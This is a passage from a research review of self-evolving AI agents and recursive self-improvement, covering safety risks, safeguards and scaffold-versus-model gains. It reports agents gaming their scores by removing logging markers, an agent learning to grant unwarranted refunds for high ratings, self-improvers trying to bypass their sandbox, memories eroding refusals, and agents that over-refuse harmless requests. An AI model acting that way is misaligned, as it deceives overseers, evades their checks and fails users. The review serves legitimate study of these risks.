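A larger study points to the content of the memories as the cause. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, gave seven models memories of harmless web and household tasks, then tested them on harmful ones. When the memories came from a fixed set of earlier tasks, unsafe behavior increased for every model on all three safety benchmarks. In a second experiment, the agents kept adding memories as they worked. The researchers also replaced the memories with harmless instructions of the same length, in case longer prompts alone made the models careless. These are the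 percentages of harmful web requests that succeeded:

| Model | No memories | With memories | Same length, no memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The researchers' explanation is that the memories describe how to complete tasks but never when to decline them. The cases in which a model had turned unsafe mostly supported this. In up to 17% of the web cases and 39% of the household ones, however, the memory had mainly fixed the format of the answer. In those cases, the agent had previously failed at the harmful task through incompetence rather than caution. Any improvement in general ability will raise this kind of measure unless the agent's refusals improve as well.

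An agent can also learn to reward hack suddenly during normal use, with customer ratings as the score. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every ten rounds. It behaved well until it granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating. At the next test, it was giving refunds to customers who shouldn't have had them.

These experiments changed memories and workflows. Neither study tested refusals in an agent that rewrites all its own code, though such an agent could make the same kinds of change. Deliberate interference is a separate danger. Roesner and Kohno (2026) found in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* that a tampered benchmark can leave flaws in evolved agents, and that these flaws often survive later evolution on clean tasks.

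### What each safeguard can catch

A sandbox limits what unreviewed code can damage. In the Hyperagents experiments, Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in a container with a restricted workspace, no general internet access, and limits on time, memory and computing power. This setup protects the host computer and stops runaway processes. A sandbox would not have stopped the agent from removing the markers, since the agent only edited code it had permission to edit. A few STOP improvers also tried to bypass their sandbox, which suggests that a sandbox is not certain to hold.

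Keeping the evaluator outside the editable code prevents an agent from rewriting its own score. The Darwin Gödel Machine did this, but its scorer relied on a log that the agent's code wrote. The evidence used for scoring must also come from outside that code. For example, if the sandbox had recorded every command, the scorer could have compared that record with what the model reported, even if the agent had changed its own log. A separate evaluator still can't distinguish a real solution from one that merely passes its tests.

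Hidden tasks help limit reward hacking because an agent can't memorize answers it has never seen. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent can still game the visible score during the search. Hidden tasks reveal this afterwards, or keep it from helping a version survive if the private scores decide which versions are kept, as in AIDE². Hidden tasks can also miss the same problems as the visible tests. The version without markers would presumably have earned a perfect score on any number of new tasks, because the same scorer would have found no markers there either.

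A logged lineage lets developers find out when a problem began and return to a version from before it. The Darwin team used one to trace the missing markers, but a log is useful only if somebody reads it and the agent can't alter it. By the time anyone finds the bad version, other lineages or stored memories may have taken something from it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 683 papers and found plenty of work on keeping bad material out and blocking harmful actions, but little evidence on repairing an agent's descendants or on whether a problem returns when evolution resumes.

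Human review can catch things that no test covers, and the removal of the markers was obvious to someone who knew what they were for. But the amount of code makes review difficult. A search can produce hundreds of versions, and Zhang and colleagues warn that self-improving systems may come to change faster than people can audit them. Srikanth and colleagues already describe their final agents as complex and hard to interpret, with parts that may do nothing. Reviewing only the edits that led to the winning agent is much more manageable, and in the marker experiment there were two.

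Scripts can do some of this review. The instruction to leave the markers alone was only a sentence in a prompt, and a short script could have rejected any child agent that no longer wrote them. ELITE enforces its editing limits this way. A script can protect only what its programmers thought to protect, so people should still review any edit that touches logging, testing or scoring, especially if the score jumps.

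### Using the search to improve safety

The Darwin Gödel Machine paper argues that the same kind of search could make agents safer. If the score included safety or transparency, versions with better safeguards would survive, just as versions with better editors do now. The paper also suggests including a component that the agent can't modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest of the system. The experiment with invented tool calls was a first trial of selecting for safety, and it produced both a partial fix and a hack that scored higher. The proposal therefore depends on a safety score that is hard to game, and safety is usually harder to score than whether a program passes its tests.

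A poor choice of score could also make an agent useless. For example, a search that rewarded only refusals would favor an agent that refuses everything. When Zhao, Zhang and colleagues let agents store memories of refusing harmful tasks, the agents behaved more safely but also began to refuse harmless requests.

A more modest step is to add safety to the regression tests. The system would give every child the same set of harmful and harmless requests, and reject any child that refused clearly fewer harmful requests or clearly more harmless ones than the original agent did. Comparing each child with its parent instead could let safety decline over many generations in steps small enough to pass as noise. With 100 harmful requests, the standard error of the refusal rate would be about 5 percentage points, so a test this small would have caught the fall in refusals from 36.3% to 5.6% in AFlow's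 workflow.

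## Estimating how far scaffold changes can go when the model is fixed

A frozen model limits how much any search can change an agent, whether the changes make it safer or less safe. Researchers disagree about how tight that limit is, and the answer matters to a team deciding whether to pay for a search or wait for the next model.

### The ceiling argument

The argument for a tight limit goes like this:

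1. Each step that an agent takes, such as diagnosing a bug or writing a line of code, is only as good as the base model.
2. A scaffold can arrange these steps, repeat them and check them, but it can't add an ability that the model lacks.
3. A poor scaffold wastes some of the model's ability, and a search can remove each kind of waste only once.
4. Gains from scaffold changes therefore shrink as the waste disappears, and stop until a better model arrives.

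Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, put part of this into mathematical form. Let V₀ be the starting quality of the agent's work on a scale from 0 to 1, and ηₜ (eta) the gain from round t. Quality can't exceed 1, so

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − V₀

Shrinking gains don't show that frozen weights hold an agent back, because a maximum score is enough to cause them. An agent that starts at 0.6 out of 1 can gain only 0.4 in total, so if every round brings some gain, the gains must shrink towards zero. The same is true of a model in training. To show that the weights hold the agent back, we would need to know that V*(W), the best score any scaffold could get from the weights W, is below the maximum. Nobody knows how to calculate this limit, and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues only assume that it exists. They also suggest that a scaffold change can widen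 the range of edits an agent is able to make. If so, gains could stay large for a long time before the agent gets near the limit.

The first premise is true of the text that the model writes but not of the results that tools return. A Python interpreter multiplies two ten-digit numbers correctly whichever model calls it. The second premise has a similar problem, because code can add memory, a search engine or exact computation. *SIA* includes an extreme case. Its meta agent rewrote the scaffold around gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, for the task of sorting Chinese criminal cases into 191 charges. Accuracy rose from 13.5% to 50.0% while the model's weights stayed frozen. The later versions relied on a conventional text classifier, a small statistical model that learns from labeled cases, so what the agent learned about Chinese law was stored outside the language model.

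A defender of the argument can reply that the model still has to write such code and use it properly. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models use "skills", written procedures that an agent can load when needed. Qwen3-32B loaded a skill in 25% of its runs and followed it in 14% of those. Claude Opus 4.6 loaded one in 96% of its runs and followed it in 76% of those. In one run, Qwen found the right skill but put the loading request inside a longer command, so the system ignored the request. A parser that accepted such requests would fix that, but getting a weak model to follow a long procedure is harder.

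The argument therefore supports a ceiling that depends on both the model and the permitted tools, but it doesn't establish how far below that ceiling current scaffolds are.

### Three sources of gain

Many gains come from removing faults in the interface between the model and its tools. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) found a typical fault when comparing mini-SWE-agent with two full products, Claude Code and OpenCode. When a model's reply reached the length limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. With Qwen3.8-27B, 34 of OpenCode's attempts ended this way, and 33 of them failed. OpenCode's solve rate was 8 to 9 points lower than that of the other two. Raising the limit increased successes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, though the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.076). A repair like this can recover only the tasks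 that failed because of the fault.

A scaffold can also raise the score by using more computation on each task. Suppose each attempt succeeds 40% of the time, independently of the others. Three attempts all fail with probability 0.6³, or 21.6%, so at least one succeeds 78.4% of the time. The agent reaches that rate if a checker always picks a successful attempt when there is one. If the checker picks no better than chance, the rate stays at 40%.

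Most real choosers fall between these two. All three attempts succeed 6.4% of the time, and 72% of the time some succeed and some fail. A chooser that picks a successful attempt in 70% of the mixed cases brings the success rate to 6.4% + 0.7 × 72%, or 57%. A majority vote can do worse than a single attempt. If all the wrong attempts give the same answer, the right answer wins only when at least two attempts are right, which happens 35% of the time.

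Real attempts also tend to fail on the same tasks. If an agent always solves the same 40% of tasks and never solves the rest, extra attempts add nothing, even with a perfect checker. In the earlier comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the starting scaffold solved 67.6% of the tasks in one attempt. Five independent attempts at that rate would have solved 99.6%, but the five real attempts solved 82.0%. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues had 30 agents, all based on Claude Sonnet or Claude Haiku 4.5, attempt the same 55 bug-fixing tasks. At least one task went unsolved by all 30, and more than half the agents failed on 23 of the tasks.

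The third source is a new method that lets the model solve tasks it would never have solved in the old scaffold. The ceiling argument rules out this kind of gain, and it is hard to demonstrate. *ReCreate* (2026) reports that GPT-4o solved 147 of 300 tasks in the best of five scaffolds, while the five combined solved 184. The paper treats the 37 extra tasks as ones a better scaffold could recover. But five runs in one scaffold would also solve more tasks combined than the best of those runs did alone. The same doubt applies to *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in each of two scaffolds but got different results on 12 of the 39 tasks, and the two scaffolds combined solved 38. Without a second run of each, we can't tell how many of the differences were due to chance.

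In some cases, researchers can check every possibility and see clearly how far scaffold changes can go. In Lu's circuit-repair program, allowing edits to all seven gates instead of four raised the number of repairable circuits from 81 to 2,187.

For real agents, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment, not yet run, that would keep the model fixed and compare four scaffolds. The simplest has no tools, the second can run tests, the third can search the code, and the fourth can write new tools and keep them. Each would make the same number of attempts at every task, and the researchers would count the tasks it solved at least once. If that count rises as the scaffold gains abilities, the scaffold is letting the model solve tasks it couldn't solve before.

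### The shape of progress

Gains from scaffold changes tend to flatten. Liu and Han cite a study by Ben Sghaier and colleagues in which 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold brought no significant gain with a fixed model, while token use nearly doubled. In *SIA*, scaffold changes alone leveled off on all three tasks. Gains also shrink when an agent repeatedly revises its own answer. In Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues' tests on bug fixes, successive revisions with Claude Sonnet raised the average score by 15.6, 6.8 and 2.9 points. Part of that decline is automatic, because solved tasks can't improve further and the unsolved ones are harder.

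But a plateau may come from the search rather than the model. *HarnessX* (2026) describes a system that stopped improving on GAIA, a varied set of assistant tasks, when it evolved one scaffold for all of them. When it kept several variants and sent each task to a suitable one, the score rose by 13.6 points over the starting scaffold and didn't fall back during 15 rounds. The single scaffold had apparently been a poor compromise between different kinds of task.

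Similar final scores from different methods might also suggest a common ceiling. The three systems in ELITE's comparison on SWE-bench Pro finished within three points of one another, but two of those agents were ten points apart on another benchmark. Lin and colleagues varied the model that writes the scaffold edits, from the small Qwen3.5-9B to Claude Opus 4.6. The average gains from seven such models differed by at most 3.1 points on any of three benchmarks. However, the gains were small, and a good editor had little room to stand out. The best average on SWE-bench Verified was 8.2 points, and the models could edit only skills there, not code.

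The strength of the model that solves the tasks made more difference. The table shows results on SWE-bench Verified, using the best of three editing models for each. The last column divides the gain by the share of tasks that the model originally failed:

| Model solving the tasks | Score before | Gain in points | Gain as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 4.4 | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 19.3 | 24% |
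| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 15.8 | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 2.4 | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 2.8 | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 2.6 | 10% |

Lin and colleagues attribute the strong models' small gains to a lack of room for improvement. This seems to be only part of the reason, since the strong models also turned a smaller share of their failures into successes (last column). On SkillsBench, a harder test, Opus 4.6 started at 25.6% and still gained only 5.8 points. Another reason may be that strong models already do much of what the skills advise.

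For weak models, *HarnessX* reports the opposite pattern. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, Qwen3.5-9B gained 44.0 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 11.2. A likely reason is that HarnessX can add code that runs automatically at fixed points in the agent's loop, so a weak model benefits without having to load a skill and follow it.

### Simple and elaborate scaffolds on the same tasks

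Engineers have spent years on elaborate scaffolds, so comparing these with a simple one gives a rough idea of how much a search over scaffolds could add. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects published scores on SWE-bench Verified. In the simple mini-SWE-agent scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8%, a gain of 24 points from the newer model. Opus 4.5 scored 77.6% in the more elaborate OpenHands, a gain of less than one point from the scaffold. Scaffolds mattered more for older models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6%, depending on the scaffold.

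Liu and Han ran a more careful comparison with current models, repeating many of the runs without any change to measure the effect of luck. These are the numbers of tasks solved, out of the 45 hardest in SWE-bench Verified, for four of their seven models. Each number is one run:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 11 | 11, 10 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 18, 18 | 22, 19 |
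| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 24, 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 |

In a typical comparison, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks, the same share as rerunning one scaffold. Switching models changed 26%. On a larger set of easier tasks, the average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent across four models was 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. Some pairings did differ, such as OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, where OpenCode led by 14 points on the hard tasks but by less than 2 on the larger set.

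Other benchmarks give similar results. In *SWE-Serve* (2026), Claude Opus 5 solved 75.5% of 53 tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 69.8% in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 75.5% in mini-SWE-agent and 73.6% in Codex. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) analyzes three open models in three scaffolds and attributes 32% of the variation in success to the task, 2.7% to the model and 0.3% to the scaffold. The model's share is probably low because the three models are close in ability.

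Several studies report much larger effects. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a test of six scaffolds in which one small model's score varied by up to 44 points. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a drop from 68% to 34% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved from SWE-agent to a general-purpose scaffold. Liu and Han mention a scaffold that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Gaps like the last two show how much a badly fitting scaffold can lower a score, but they aren't evidence that a search could add 30 points to a scaffold that already works.

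*JIT-Agent* (2026) is better evidence that scaffolds still have room to improve. Its system generates a scaffold for each task. With these scaffolds, DeepSeek-V4-Flash outscored the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro by an average of 8.7 points on research, office and planning tasks, so the scaffold made more difference there than a step up in model size. But the comparison doesn't show what the larger model would have scored with generated scaffolds.

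The choice of scaffold can affect costs much more than scores. In Liu and Han's tests, the most expensive scaffold cost between 3% and 300% more per attempt than the cheapest, depending on the model. With GLM-5.3-Flash, a solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. A team with a good scaffold may therefore benefit sooner from looking for a cheaper one than from looking for a higher-scoring one.

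### Whether stronger models need less scaffolding

If developers train new models to do what scaffolds used to do, elaborate scaffolds should help less with each generation. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, find this pattern in bug fixing. In published scores on SWE-bench Verified, OpenHands beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 5.5 with Claude 4 Sonnet. In their tests on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead fell from about 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.7 with Qwen3.7-Max. The Qwen decline could be noise, because even with 445 tasks, Liu and Han could reliably detect only differences of about 5 points or more. Among DeepSeek models, OpenCode helped the middle generations most and the weakest and strongest very little.

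The pattern reverses on ProgramBench, where the agent has to write a whole program that behaves like an existing one. OpenCode gave the weaker models no more help than it gave the stronger ones, and only the latest models gained consistently. These are the scores of the two strongest models on all 200 tasks:

| Scaffold | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 42.9 | 45.1 |
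| NanoHarness | 50.3 | 51.4 |
| OpenCode | 51.7 | 52.5 |
| Claude Code | 52.3 | 52.8 |

Hu and colleagues built NanoHarness by adding five components to mini-SWE-agent, and tested each one separately. With Qwen, subagents for specific jobs, such as comparing the new program's behavior with the original's, raised the score by 5.9 points, and file tools raised it by 4.6. Compressing the conversation lowered the score by 4.9 points, presumably because the agent lost details it needed later. On one task, the agent tried out the original program 133 times in mini-SWE-agent and passed 25% of the tests, while in NanoHarness it made 43 better-chosen trials and passed 68%.

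How much a scaffold change helps appears to depend on the kind of task as well as the strength of the model. Self-Harness, by Zhang and colleagues, helped GLM-5 far more on AppWorld than on SWE-bench Verified, and even Claude Opus 4.8, a strong model, gained a lot from rewriting its scaffold on the long games of ARC-AGI-3. Hu and colleagues suggest that developers have trained recent models heavily on bug fixing, so a simple scaffold would be enough for it. If that is right, scaffolds will keep helping strong models on tasks that are long, unfamiliar or both, until developers train models heavily on those tasks too.

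### Changing the weights as well

When scaffold changes stop helping, a system can train the model on records of successful work done with the scaffold. In the loop that *Co-Harness* (2026) describes, a better scaffold produces cleaner records, and training on them produces a stronger model. The stronger model then reaches problems that the weaker one never got to, and the next round of scaffold changes addresses them.

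In *SIA*, the meta agent is Claude Sonnet 4.6, which switches from rewriting the scaffold to training gpt-oss-120b when the score stalls. The training adjusts a small set of added weights by reinforcement learning. The results on its three tasks were:

| Task | First scaffold | Scaffold changes only | Scaffold and weight changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting criminal charges (accuracy) | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
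| Writing fast chip code (relative speed) | 1 | 1.14 | 14.02 |
| Cleaning gene-expression data (score) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

The gains are large, but they don't prove that the scaffold had reached its limit. On the gene data, the trained model's improvement came from two lines of code that remove negative values and round the rest to whole numbers. A scaffold edit could have added those lines, so the scaffold search had missed an easy improvement. On the legal task, the training rewarded programs for their results on the test cases, so the 70.1% isn't a clean held-out score. The paper also has no comparison in which the frozen model gets as many extra attempts as the training used. The chip code result is the strongest evidence of a limit, because the twelvefold difference in speed is far larger than the gains the scaffold search had been finding.

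Other systems show smaller or less direct gains. In *HarnessX*, training the model alongside the scaffold added 4.7 points over scaffold changes alone. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to solve tasks and to edit parts of its scaffold. The trained model matched the much larger GPT-OSS-120B at classifying text, although Claude Code had designed the larger model's scaffold. *Evo²* (2026) describes training only the model that edits the scaffold and keeping the model that solves the tasks fixed. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that this may not help much, because strong and weak editors produced similar gains.

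An agent can also take over part of the training process. In *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026), an agent looks for a weakness in the latest model and plans a small addition to the training data. It then generates or downloads the data, checks it, retrains the model and tests the result. If progress stalls, the agent changes how it looks for weaknesses. SIA's meta agent also chooses the training algorithm, but only from established methods.

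*SIA* doesn't report what its training cost, but it needed high-end H100 processors and access to the model's weights, which a team renting a closed model may not have. Ren and colleagues describe weight changes as slower than scaffold changes but better at spreading a gain across varied tasks. *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026) warns that a scaffold tuned to one model depends on how that model plans and acts, so it may no longer fit after the weights change. The paper recommends training the model on corrections to its own attempts, because copying a stronger model's runs can change its behavior too much. *VACE* (2026) describes a related precaution, validating each scaffold edit with the current weights.

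Training doesn't remove the risk of reward hacking either. In SIA the scaffold and the weights both adapt to the same scorer, so each can come to depend on flaws that the other exploits. The resulting agent may score well but fail when either part changes.

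## Judging whether this is recursive self-improvement

Many of these systems are called "recursive self-improvement", or RSI. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that the phrase became popular on social media after Anthropic said its model Claude wrote 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of Claude Code. People now use the term for anything from an agent that keeps notes to a future machine that builds its own successor, so whether an agent qualifies depends on the definition.

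### Definitions and four tests

The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) quotes him calling such a machine "the last invention that man need ever make". According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about risks from AI, later defined the idea more strictly as self-improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, not just its performance on tasks.

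Definitions from 2026 differ just as much. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* requires only that an AI system help modify itself, keep the changes and use them in later work and later improvements. An agent with a playbook could meet that definition. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* calls such retained changes "self-evolution" and reserves "recursive" for systems that also revise the part that makes the changes. In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag, a researcher at Google DeepMind, also requires that each successor be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a stronger form in which AI systems do most of the work with limited human direction.

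Together these definitions suggest four tests:

1. Inheritance: later versions keep the changes.
2. Better improver: a later version is better at making improvements, not only at solving tasks.
3. Undiminished returns: the gain per unit of effort doesn't shrink from one version to the next.
4. Independence: the process doesn't rely on people or on a fixed outside model.

The third test is slightly easier than Sunehag's condition, which requires the returns to grow.

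### Inheritance

Nearly all the systems pass the inheritance test. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as RSI, and found only four whose systems made changes that lasted no longer than a single task. But a system can pass on a change that does no good. In *RSI-Env* (2026), an environment where agents may edit their scaffold and train their model, a new version must load and produce output before it replaces the old one. According to the agent's instructions, passing this check doesn't show that the new version is better.

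An inherited change may also not affect how the system makes the next one. Lu cites a distinction by Duan and colleagues between structural recursion, in which an inherited change controls a later round of improvement, and effective recursion, in which it also leads to better successors. The Darwin Gödel Machine is structurally recursive because each child may later edit itself. The main run of AIDE², which rewrites a machine-learning research agent, was not structurally recursive, because the company's human-engineered agent made every edit and never changed. Srikanth and colleagues still call it recursive self-improvement because each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits.

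### Better solver or better improver

A higher coding score is weak evidence that an agent has become better at editing itself. A benchmark task comes with a problem description and tests that define success, whereas an agent modifying itself must first decide what is worth changing, and its only feedback may be a noisy score. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 made that decision, so the agent's own judgment about what to change was hardly tested. Zhang and colleagues, whose team built both that system and Hyperagents, describe the assumption that the two skills match as a limitation. There is some reason to doubt that they do, because better parents did not produce better edits in the logs analyzed by He.

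Scores along a run can't settle the question either, because the agent and its improver change together. Suppose an old improver raises an old agent by ten tasks, and later a new improver raises a new agent by four:

| Starting agent | Old improver | New improver |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent, solves 24 of 60 | +10 | not measured |
| New agent, solves 44 of 60 | not measured | +4 |

The improver may look worse only because the new agent has fewer easy faults left to fix. The new improver is better if the old one would have gained only one task from the new agent, and worse if the old one would have gained eight. The run doesn't show which is true. Chen, Zhu and Zheng prove that when each version's code determines its improver, even an unlimited number of such runs can't separate the improver's effect from that of its starting point.

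A fair comparison of improvers needs starting agents with identical code, not just equal scores. Two agents can both score zero, one because its answers are in the wrong format and the other because it can't do the task. Any competent improver will raise the first agent's score far more.

### The experiment that would settle it

The remedy is to fill in the missing cells of the table. Lu, whose October 2026 paper separates faster search from wider capability, sets out what such a comparison needs:

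1. Fix the tasks, the scoring, the permitted edits and the starting agent.
2. Give the old and new improvers that same agent and the same information.
3. Give them equal budgets. An equal number of generations isn't enough, because one improver's candidates may cost more to run.
4. Compare the gains on held-out tasks at each level of spending, counting test runs, tokens and computing time.

The notes an improver brings with it may include general advice on how to improve agents, which is part of what the test should measure. But notes that contain solutions to the test tasks would give the new improver an unfair advantage. Chen, Zhu and Zheng excluded one system's comparison for this reason.

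Of the 90 studies reviewed, 26 claim to produce a better improver. Of these, 23 report some related comparison, and the proposed system does better in 22. But only four studies compare an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points with equal budgets. Another seven compare a full run in which the improver can change with one in which it stays fixed, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's ablation did. This tests whether letting the improver change gives better results over a run, but the improvers in the two runs are soon working on different agents.

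One of the four is STOP, in which the improver's rewritten version beat the seed version with GPT-4 but not with weaker models. Another is MetaRSI, in which the original improver added 4.9 points to a system and the updated one added 7.2 points to an identical copy. The audit did not count Hyperagents, because the version available in October transferred the task agent along with the meta agent. The November revision also transferred the meta agent alone, and that agent raised the starting task agent's score far more than the starting meta agent could. This seems to meet the same-start requirement, although the researchers equalized the number of attempts, not the cost.

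The evidence that agents can become better improvers is therefore real but limited. The Hyperagents result shows that a very weak improver can get better, but it doesn't show that an evolved improver can beat a good one built by people. It also leaves open whether an improved improver can improve itself, which *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) treats as a separate question.

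Srikanth and colleagues did compare an evolved improver with a strong human-engineered one, in what they call an ignition test. Both improvers worked on copies of the best agent from the first half of the AIDE² run, for 50 steps, three times each. The evolved improver was that agent itself, and the other was the human-engineered agent that had produced it. The final grades averaged 0.780 for the evolved improver and 0.782 for the human-engineered one. The evolved improver got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the other, but the researchers call the whole result inconclusive.

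Three runs each could only have revealed a large difference. If final grades vary between runs with a standard deviation of s, the difference between two averages of n runs has a standard error of

SE = s · √(2/n)

If s is the standard deviation between runs, then with three runs of each improver, one would have to lead by about 1.6s for the difference to reach two standard errors. A lead of 0.5s would need 32 runs of each. The full 100-version AIDE² run took eight days, which helps explain why hardly anyone has done this experiment properly.

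### Whether returns shrink

No system has shown undiminished returns. A rising curve of accepted improvements is not enough, because selection produces one even when every edit is useless. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate how often a new version would set a record by luck if all versions were equally good and their scores differed only by independent noise. For N proposals, the expected number of records is

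1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1)

AIDE² accepted seven of the 99 proposals in its main run. Two further runs accepted two and four, which brings the average to 4.3. Luck alone would produce about 4.2 acceptances from 99 proposals, or slightly fewer because some proposals crashed and received no grade. The number of accepted rewrites is therefore not itself evidence of progress. The better evidence is that the final agent from the main run beat the starting one on four outside benchmarks.

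When scores differ only by chance, new records also become rarer over time. In the same calculation, about two of the 4.2 records come from the first ten proposals and the other two from the remaining 89. A slowdown in accepted edits therefore doesn't prove that the improver is running out of useful changes to propose.

Tests on outside tasks after each round are more useful, and some show gains shrinking steeply. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite ECG-RSI, a system that revises how it produces training data. Its gains on seven outside benchmarks were 13.07 points in the first round, 3.01 in the second and 0.38 in the third. But gains could shrink this way just because the benchmarks have a maximum score, so the decline doesn't show that returns must shrink in general.

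A fair test of this condition would repeat the same-start comparison for a series of improvers and check whether each one keeps its advantage over the last after counting all the resources used. The audit lists one study with this design, which ran the meta agents from five successive rounds on the same starting task agent, but the study doesn't state that the budgets were equal.

### What comes from outside

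All these systems fail the independence test if we apply it strictly. People chose the tasks and wrote the scoring and most of the selection rules. The ability to write useful edits comes mainly from a model that someone else trained. In AIDE², Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the edits, Gemini 3 Flash ran the edited agents, and a fixed rule kept the agent with the highest grade.

People may also keep a system going in ways its final score doesn't show. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe a robotics study in which people repaired the scaffold about twice for every new skill the system accepted. After 123 rounds, the robot had never completed its target task.

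No system could pass an extreme version of this test. In Lu's argument, a person privately wants either the answer 0 or the answer 1, and nothing in the agent's code or input reveals which. Any answer would be wrong under one of the two goals, so an agent that must be right under both has to find out what the person wants or give no answer. But the person only has to provide this information once, so the argument doesn't show that people must stay involved in every round. A reasonable test would let people set the goal and would measure how much of the remaining work they do.

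Removing people from the scoring also makes any reported gain harder to trust. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a July survey of 1,250 papers, found stronger demonstrated self-improvement where the checks behind it were stronger. It ranks formal proof checkers as the strongest check and a model's opinion of its own work as the weakest. A system that wrote its own tests would be more independent, but its scores would be weaker evidence of improvement without some outside reference.

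### Three positions

Jeff Clune's group, which built the Darwin Gödel Machine, sees these systems as a first working form of recursive self-improvement. The Hyperagents paper, from Clune's group and Meta, describes the Darwin Gödel Machine as a practical instance of it in coding and puts its successors in the same category, including the Huxley-Gödel Machine from Jürgen Schmidhuber's group. The best argument for this view is that an agent can now change the code that makes its next change, and in Hyperagents the changed improver worked better on a kind of task it had never seen. Critics can reply that the name implies acceleration, which nobody has observed.

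The researchers largely concede this. Zhang and colleagues don't claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement, and the audit quotes similar caveats from other teams. The Frontis-MA1 paper describes its work as a step that does not yet achieve recursive self-improvement, and the A-Evolve-Training paper doesn't interpret its result as evidence of it.

A more sceptical view is that "recursive self-improvement" is a grand name for ordinary program search. A fixed model proposes programs, a benchmark scores them and a rule keeps the good ones, much as in older evolutionary methods. Two results support this view. In a simulation by He, edits with no average benefit were enough to reproduce the Darwin Gödel Machine's result, and Gideoni and colleagues found that independent random sampling matched an evolutionary search for scaffolds. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* also traces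 many of the new techniques to established machine learning, though it still calls the process recursive self-improvement.

The sceptical view fits AIDE²'s main run and most workflow searches well, but it doesn't fully explain Hyperagents. The best evidence against it is the transferred meta agent, which took over the searching and got better results than its starting version. Ordinary program search doesn't hand the searching over to the programs it finds.

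Others expect the important loop to run through training new models. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines recursive improvement as AI advancing its own research and development, which produces better AI that can advance it further. Chen, Wang and Qu report that Anthropic has a similar view and uses "closing the loop" to mean agents designing and training their successors. In Anthropic's account, current systems are already far along in carrying out the work but still depend on people to choose research directions. The argument for this position is that a frozen model limits how much an agent can improve, while new weights can raise that limit and improve performance on many tasks at once.

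Defenders of scaffold research can argue that the scaffold loop and the training loop are connected. AIDE² improves an agent that does machine-learning research, and a better research agent could help train the next model. The training loop hasn't been shown to produce sustained recursive improvement either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that growing AI participation in research doesn't by itself demonstrate such improvement. For example, AI could come to write all of a company's code without each new model being easier to improve than the last.

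*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a September 2026 survey by Wu, Wen and colleagues, takes a position between these. It concludes that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones. Existing studies do not yet establish that self-improvement can be unrestricted or reliably accelerate.

### What forecasters can infer

A forecaster can infer that a model's scores may keep rising after its release as scaffolds improve, and that AI can take over some of the engineering. In eight days, AIDE² turned a pared-down agent into one that matched or beat the company's own agent on four outside benchmarks. But the company's agent, which people had spent two years building, made the edits, so the result also depended on that earlier human work.

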